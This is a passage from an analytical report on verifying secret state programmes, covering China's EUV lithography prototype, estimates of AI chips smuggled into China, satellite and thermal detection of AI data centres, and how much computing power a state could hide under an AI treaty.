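The formula gives about 5 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, although it is less reliable for such small events. A tester can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, in the best conditions, by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. A muffled nuclear explosion of nearly 400 tonnes could therefore have caused the same tremor, but so could a modest chemical blast or a small earthquake. Seismologists usually distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing different kinds of wave, since an explosion pushes outwards in all directions while an earthquake makes rock slide sideways. This is difficult with a faint signal from one distant station.

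The public seismic record thus neither proves nor rules out a test. Satellite images cannot settle the matter either. In 2021 private analysts found new underground facilities at a Chinese test site, which shows that China was maintaining or expanding the site, but not that it had detonated anything there. Radioactive gas leaking from the ground would be much stronger evidence, but American officials did not cite any when they made the accusation. The test ban treaty would let inspectors search the site for such gas, but only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

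## China's lithography project and the smuggling of AI chips

Satellites did little to expose China's secret lithography project or the smuggling of American AI chips into China. A missile silo field covers hundreds of square kilometres of open desert, but a machine for making computer chips fits inside one factory, and the chips fit in a crate. Most of the evidence came from people who talked and from records of hiring, buying and selling.

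### The machine in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters published Potkin's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, which reported that Chinese engineers had secretly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen.

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure has a width w of roughly

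w = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in demanding work. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so their narrowest lines are about 43 nanometres wide. EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which gives lines about 12 nanometres wide. Chipmakers can get finer patterns from a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and tends to spoil more chips.

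The machine makes EUV light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that take months to produce. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, at about $250 million each. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there.

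The Shenzhen team finished its prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are the size of a school bus. When Reuters reported on the prototype, it had produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. This was mainly because the team could not get mirrors and other optics as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

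### False names and second-hand parts

The Chinese government runs the project as part of a semiconductor strategy led by Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of President Xi Jinping. Huawei coordinates the firms and state institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers on the project. Potkin's sources called it China's Manhattan Project, and some of its methods resemble those General Groves used. Huawei keeps its teams apart, and few of its employees know the scope of the work. Staff on the chip teams often sleep on site during the working week, and those with more sensitive tasks have restricted access to phones.

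The key recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. One of them received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and his employers told him to call them by their false names. No one outside was to know what the recruits were building, or even that they were there. Although the aliases did not fool old colleagues, they may have worked better on everyone else, because so few people understand EUV machines that a list of real names would almost give away the building's purpose.

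Recruiting from such a small group also creates witnesses, because people who turn down an offer have no reason to keep it secret. China began a drive in 2019 to hire chip experts working abroad, with bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Two engineers still at ASML told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

The project got parts by salvaging older ASML machines and buying from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using chains of intermediary companies to hide the buyer. Sources also said that the prototype contained export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, each in front of a camera that records the process.

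### What was already public

China had never hidden its wish to make its own advanced chips. In March 2025 the Changchun Institute of Optics, which Potkin credits with the advance that made the prototype work, was openly advertising for lithography researchers. Cao's *Chinese institute offers ‘uncapped’ pay to researchers in chipmaking gear development* treats this recruitment as a sign of how much effort China was making. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, led a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost in April that the team's light source turned 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into EUV light, more than half the figure for commercial machines.

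An outsider reading these documents could have worked out that a national effort existed and what it was for. China hid the prototype's location, its builders' names and their progress more effectively. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, although the prototype was already running. He may still be right, since ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips.

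The public learned of the prototype less than a year after its completion, but about six years after the recruitment drive began. Foreign governments may have known sooner. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of technology companies. After the Reuters report, Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) cited a prominent China watcher who thought it showed a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

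The central claims come from two anonymous people, with others supporting particular points. The Chinese government did not respond to questions. The claims are technically plausible. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the task was feasible and that China had the advantage of knowing that a commercial machine exists. Soviet physicists had a similar advantage after Hiroshima, because they knew that an atomic bomb could work.

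### Denials and announcements in 2026

In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its top machines might have reached China. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web, his staff believed they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV components and transport equipment there, but had repeatedly declined to show it. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that the company said it had never shipped an EUV machine to the country. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the evidence. ASML could be telling the truth even if parts of its machines reached China second-hand.

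A month later a single source told Reuters that China had begun mass-producing DUV machines at Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with no website. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, was able to check part of this in public records. Aishengna had registered in August 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it shared an address with a lithography start-up. The source said Aishengna had absorbed the start-up's team. Even a company without a website needs a registered address and has to advertise for staff. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's main DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML.

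By the autumn of 2026 Chinese companies were discussing EUV openly. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists on 29 September that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use light sources with an output of 250 watts or more.

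In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Korean specialists doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, thought China's announcements of progress might be meant to persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless. A leak about a secret prototype could serve the same purpose, although there is no evidence that Potkin's sources intended this. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, expects China to have its own advanced lithography tools by 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*), but Nvidia would gain from looser export controls.

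### Counting smuggled chips

Until China can make enough advanced AI chips, its companies have a strong incentive to get American ones. The United States restricted exports of these chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Smugglers responded to these controls by buying chips through companies in other countries and sending them on to China.

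Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power had reached China through smuggling by the end of 2025. It measures the total in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch estimated this total twice, once from chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from chips reaching users in China, since every smuggled chip has to do both.

Epoch listed cases of chips diverted from the supply chain, using indictments and press investigations. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the smallest involves a college student with six chips. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the computing power. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean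 cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch then adjusted the list for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. A rough version of the calculation shows that the assumed detection rate matters most. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all those in the smaller cases reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or about 150,000 after Epoch's typical discount of 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80 per cent, it is 190,000.

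Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch's central estimate of 25 per cent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. Its main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

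Epoch estimated resales by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. Reporters could find sellers online because selling these chips is legal in China and sellers need customers. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 sellers in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. If 75 sellers each sold 1,500 chips a year, they would handle about 112,000. Epoch assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen, which would raise the total to about 137,000.

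None of these inputs is known exactly, so Epoch ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each from a plausible range. Epoch then averaged the results for diversion and resale, giving more weight to diversion because indictments list specific quantities for some of those cases.

| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
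| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. But the combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone, because averaging two uncertain numbers tends to cancel out extreme values. This is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely independent, and they may not be, since both methods rely on press investigations and five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, yet its diversion estimate leaves a 5 per cent chance that it is below 180,000.

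An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated a median of 452,000, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. That estimate and Epoch's resale model both build on the same earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so the ChinaTalk figure is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Most of the cases involve brokers, traders and cloud companies who were hiding the chips from American officials and suppliers, not from other people in China. A state agency buying for a hidden AI project would not need to advertise, so the resale evidence is weakest for such buyers, who would matter most. Epoch also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, a practice that is generally legal.

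### Prosecutors, inspectors and senators

Few of the allegations have been tested in court. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100-equivalents believed to have reached China. The Supermicro indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers arrived there in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered went to China, since the company could not have stored or used so many. Officials had put a hold on shipments to that company long before the indictment made the allegations public, so investigators know more than the public record shows.

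Nvidia checks some customers itself. One broker's $120 million order, supposedly for a Chinese electrical appliance company, was large enough to require an inspection. Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A gap of 50,000 processors is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show where they went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

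On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not acknowledged this before. He said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though both Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. He denied giving her sensitive company information and said he did not believe she was a spy. His testimony makes it harder to dismiss the smuggling as rumour, but it does not help to choose between the estimates of 290,000 and 1.6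 million.

### How the same data expose spies

Patents, job advertisements and company registers helped reporters trace engineers and suppliers. Security services can use similar data, and much that is not public, to trace spies. Mulligan (2026), a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA officer, describes this problem in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The views in it are his own, not the government's.

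An intelligence officer may leave a package at a hidden spot for an agent to collect a week later. In the past, both were fairly safe if nobody followed them at the time. Now cameras may record their journeys there and back, and the recordings can be kept indefinitely. Security services used to have too few people to search so much footage, nearly all of which shows innocent activity. AI can recognise faces, compare journeys and pick out two strangers who pass unusually close to each other, so a service can uncover a meeting long after it took place.

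Mulligan points out that many people drop paper cups in the street every day, and cameras can't show which cup contains a memory card. But a security service can check every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. Intelligence officers posing as diplomats are easy to suspect, so Mulligan expects intelligence services to use more officers with no visible link to their government.

He nevertheless thinks AI will make human sources more important, for three reasons. AI will make satellite images and other technical intelligence cheap enough for everyone, so they will give a government less of an advantage over its rivals. It will also fill the remaining channels with fakes. If a country produced ten fake phone calls for each one worth intercepting, an eavesdropper might need someone inside to identify the real one. Finally, AI may make electronic messages easier to forge or intercept, while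 two people who meet in person can be fairly sure who they are talking to.

AI could make evidence about hidden programmes easier to fake. In 2007 American analysts trusted photographs of Syria's reactor because a duct and a window matched satellite images, and AI could help someone forge that kind of match. An informant known as Curveball misled American intelligence with little more than a story. Mulligan warns that someone like him could now use a language model to keep his account consistent and image generators to supply the pictures.

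The argument about cheap technical intelligence matters less here. Satellite images reveal a silo field just as well when every government can buy them, though none gains an advantage over the others. But they were never likely to reveal the progress of a machine inside a Shenzhen laboratory, so Reuters needed people who knew about the project.

Mulligan's argument concerns the value of each human source. He accepts that there may be fewer sources overall as AI systems replace people who have access to secrets. A government could therefore come to depend more on its spies while learning less from them.

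## AI data centres in satellite images

Smuggled AI chips fit in a crate, but training a large model takes thousands of chips running together in a data centre. Much of the equipment that powers and cools them stands outdoors. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest by power that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone. The 96 sites Epoch tracks can together draw 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Researchers can use satellite images to follow the construction of such sites and estimate their power, but they have much more trouble with small sites and with finding out what the chips inside are doing.

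### Fans, generators and substations

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling equipment is the most useful. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling system's capacity is a guide to the site's power. The equipment usually looks like rectangular units topped with fans, on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation, which converts power from the grid to a lower voltage, looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. In China the substation is often in its own building, with only the cables showing.

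According to the Federation of American Scientists, a very large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data centre.

A data centre is easier to observe while it is being built than once it is running. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add a roof and walls, then install the cooling equipment and substations. Each step changes a large area, so even free, blurry images can show it. Once the site is finished, little changes except the cars in the car park. As at Natanz, a picture taken before the roof goes on can be more useful than many later ones, because the foundations may show how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

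### From fans to chips

Epoch usually learns of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media before it looks at any satellite images. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They found other data centres, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, by accident while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

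They then look for local permits. A data centre's diesel generators pollute the air, so it normally needs an air quality permit in the United States, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name.

To estimate a site's power, the researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. Counting the fans on each unit takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into a cooling capacity for each unit. The power available to the computers, or IT power, is then

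IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The site's total power is about 1.2 times its IT power for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 times for others.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW using standard conversions.

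The last step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

This overhead, typically a factor of 1.74, covers the other electronics in and around the servers. A site with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each. But the researchers seldom know which chips a site uses, so they usually infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

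### How accurate are the estimates?

According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as much as double or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice the errors seem to be smaller. Epoch estimates that 80 per cent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of it. These comparisons are a weaker test than they appear, because Epoch had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data.

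Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. When Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

Independent sources reduce this risk. For the data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of the power per building, based on reported figures and its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

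### How many of the world's chips have an address?

Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch had traced 15 per cent of chips to a building, but the figure was already old. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes it as Epoch's November 2025 estimate of the share of computing capacity, not the number of chips. Epoch's project had just started then and covered 13 sites, all in the United States.

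By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide because the world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales.

Coverage therefore roughly tripled in a year. This is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a government that wanted to hide a site, because most owners had announced their projects, applied for permits or attracted press coverage. Epoch warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could together have significant computing power. It often has no permits to consult outside the United States.

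### A builder's claims in Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check what two companies had said or had permission to do. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. The site would have 20 halls of 5 MW each and start operating by the third quarter of 2025.

The first claim was true. A free European image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a road. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows only two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, from which nobody could have told that a data centre was coming.

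On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and bare ground at the eastern end of the building. The steel frame was nearing completion only in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images also made the original opening date look impossible. In its April update the company said it would complete the first phase in December 2026, which fitted the images much better.

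### Counting turbines in Memphis

The other site was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips. The grid supplied too little power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it had permission for 15 temporary ones. In spring 2025 campaigners commissioned a flight over the site, and the photographs showed 35 turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

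The campaigners exposed the turbines in Memphis by photographing them from an aeroplane, which they could do because the United States allows such flights. A government hiding a project could close its airspace, but it could not keep satellites from passing overhead, and turbines are large enough to count from orbit.

Electrical power was harder to estimate precisely from the images. The local utility had said that one substation at Colossus would supply 150 MW. A newer one was about the same size, so an analyst could infer that it would supply about as much. The utility later confirmed this, but it also said that the first substation was supplying 142 MW and an older one nearby was supplying another 8 MW. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published total was 300 MW.

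In both cases the analyst knew the site's address, owner and purpose before looking at it. According to the Federation's study, images alone may not be well suited to finding unknown data centres, even very large ones, because the main buildings can be too generic.

### A classifier and its four misses

Software might make such a search practical. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program for finding data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

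Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites the sample contained, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If there were five large sites, a program that finds 55 per cent of such sites would find all five about one time in twenty. With 50, a program would need a detection rate of about 94 per cent to have the same chance of finding them all. Four misses are also too few to locate the limit exactly, and the range between 3.2 and 10 MW is untested.

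They do not give a false-alarm rate either. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 5,900 false leads, several times the number of large data centres in the world.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They note that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

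### The same chips at four sizes

Their comparison of cooling equipment gives a better reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. The table extends the comparison to a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, using the capacity of the Omaha towers. The American building counts are their percentages multiplied by the total of 5.9 million buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
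|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | About 2.5 million American buildings with packaged air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | One or more air-cooled chillers | About 180,000 American buildings with central chillers, such as hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of the same size; some factories and other data centres |
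| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Four or five towers like Omaha's, or 100 or more air-cooled chillers | Mainly other large data centres and heavy industry |

At the smallest size, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container, so even a perfect satellite image might give an analyst no reason to examine it further. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers are visible, but a supermarket or an office block may have the same kind.

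At 10,000, by contrast, the computers need only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but their cooling equipment would suit a much larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a group of towers beside such a small building is an anomaly. But 3 per cent of nearly six million buildings is still well over 150,000, so a tower alone is not enough, and an analyst has to notice that the towers are too big for the building.

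A satellite image may show beyond doubt that a site with 100,000 chips is a data centre and not, for example, a hotel, without showing that it is used for AI. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and most data centre electricity at the time went to work other than AI.

The power figures in the table are approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt per chip, or 100 MW for 100,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, which is equivalent to about 120 MW for 100,000. Epoch's figures for New Carlisle work out at 127 MW of IT power per 100,000 H100-equivalents, which sources often round to 130 MW. The estimates differ because of the type of chip and how much other equipment they include.

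Some real sites fall between the sizes in the table. Epoch AI's page on the Start Campus site at Sines, Portugal, lists 32,000 H100-equivalents and 33 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW.

The rows will also shift as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, computing capacity that needs 120 MW today would need only 10 MW in a little over five years, the size at which Clymer's program began to miss sites. Epoch expects Omaha to have more than four times its present computing capacity by the third quarter of 2028, with only two thirds more power.

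### What a roof does not reveal

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking it. According to a study by the Federation of American Scientists, they thought the number of chips, their type and their power consumption were hard to determine from a picture. The Federation accepts that images can't show the chips, but argues that they still provide an independent check on construction and a broad estimate of capacity.

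This reply is sound for power but does not answer the objection about computing capacity. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene, yet Epoch estimates that it has a fifth less computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips. Someone with only the satellite images would rank their computing capacity in the wrong order. Epoch can correct for this because it knows roughly which chips suppliers have sold to Amazon and Oracle. It would not have this information about chips that a government had bought through front companies.

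Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are for. The same building could be used to train a new model, run an existing one for the public or forecast the weather. Even for American sites, Epoch often does not know which AI company is renting the computers or how many of them it uses. If an agreement banned only certain kinds of training, investigators who found a data centre would still have to establish what it was being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore expects satellite images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

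### Heat seen from orbit

Ordinary images show the cooling equipment but not whether it is running. Thermal images can show this because they record the heat that surfaces give off. In December 2025 SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, released a 3.5-metre resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). It showed heat from the cooling systems and substations. The company launched a new satellite with the same resolution in March 2026.

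A series of thermal images could show when a site starts up. Payload, a space industry publication, suggests that investors might learn this before the owner announces it. Thermal images should also help with buildings whose cooling is hard to make out, because the heat still has to leave somewhere. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch's model can't yet handle such buildings.

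The images show that something inside a building is using a lot of power, but not whether it is AI. The bitcoin mine in the Rockdale picture gives off the same kind of heat as an AI data centre. A SatVu executive overstated what the images reveal when telling Payload that they show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure".

### Shared and buried sites

Cooling and power equipment is a less reliable guide to computing power at mixed-use sites. In an office tower or on a factory estate, the chillers and generators may serve other tenants, and a nearby substation may supply the whole district. At Ajman, a utility's power station stood beside the data centre. Analysts would overestimate a shared site's AI computing power if they attributed all the cooling to AI, but they would miss the data centre altogether if they attributed none of it.

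An underground data centre has no large, pale roof or visible foundations, but it still gives off heat and needs power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares underground sites with data centres on the seabed, at a scale of 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to the paper, underground sites may be easier to detect once they are finished, but their construction is harder to recognise, because digging can pass for mining or civil engineering. Satellites would probably be good at tracking the construction of underwater sites, especially alongside supply-chain checks, but thermal images of a working site would be useful only in very shallow or calm water. The best chance of finding an underground site may therefore come after it is finished, and the best chance of finding an underwater one while it is being built, so an observer who looks only for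 finished data centres above ground would miss both.

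## How large an AI project could a state hide?

To break an agreement limiting AI, a state would need chips that nobody was monitoring. Published guesses about how many it could hide range from 10,000 H100-equivalents to well over a million, mainly because they are answers to different questions. Nobody has been able to test them, since no such agreement exists.

### From 10,000 chips to 1.5 million

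Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a single site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say that this range is very uncertain and that active concealment needs more study.

Koopmanschap and Barten also use sales records of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Researchers had not traced 4.5 million of these chips to an owner. About 1.1 million of the untraced chips were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could contain no more than about a million chips.

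The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgement, and the ceiling could be wrong in either direction. It is too high in that reaching it would require every missing chip in the world to end up in the same place. It may be too low because a company's purchase records do not show where its chips are now, and because a government could take over chips from a company whose records are in perfect order.

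A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organisation that proposed the treaty to restrict AI development, guesses that the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips would escape monitoring under the treaty. This is the total for all countries, so a single state would probably have fewer. The researcher expects the total to fall as chips wear out and investigators find more of them.

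The most detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything) until 2040. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power China could divert without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal and both sides were competent. The 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, it gets about 500,000.

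In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The secret Chinese project has 500,000 of them, or 0.25 per cent.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the scenario's investigators reach such a small remainder. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, investigators have accounted for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They still cannot trace about 1 per cent of all sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of these. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

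Those figures imply a world total of 280 million H100-equivalents by then, so the untraced 0.5 per cent is about 1.4 million. The rewards would have to recover about two thirds of these to leave 500,000. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, is a little less optimistic in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where 1.5 per cent of chips stay hidden.

| What the estimate covers | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
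|---|---|---|
| One deliberately hidden site, today | 10,000–100,000 | 0.05–0.5% |
| Ceiling from sales records, today | about 1 million | 5% |
| All chips that escape the MIRI treaty | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% |
| Chinese diversion before a 2029 deal, 80% interval | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% |
| The same, median | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Secret project in the 2029 scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |

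In the first three rows, the world total is the 20.2 million chips in the sales records, with each chip counted as one H100-equivalent, which is only approximately right. In the last three rows, the world total is 200 million.

The estimates are mostly compatible. A state could have several hidden sites, so a limit of 100,000 on one site is consistent with a total of 500,000. The AI Futures Project also assumes ten times as many chips in the world, so a cheating state could take many more without being noticed. As a share of the world's chips, its median is well below the ceiling that Koopmanschap and Barten derive for today. The remaining disagreement is about government competence. The AI Futures Project assumes that the American government carries out its policies well, and its team had differing intuitions about the result.

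### What the hidden chips could do

The danger depends partly on where an agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four of the proposals cap the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The MIRI treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷.

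An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a hidden cluster would reach the limits in these times:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

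A site at the bottom of Koopmanschap and Barten's range could break the strictest limit in a few days but would need eight years to break the loosest. The MIRI treaty also requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. That is about a six-hundredth of the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten think observers would still find most sites, so the treaty must rely on something other than satellites to enforce this requirement.

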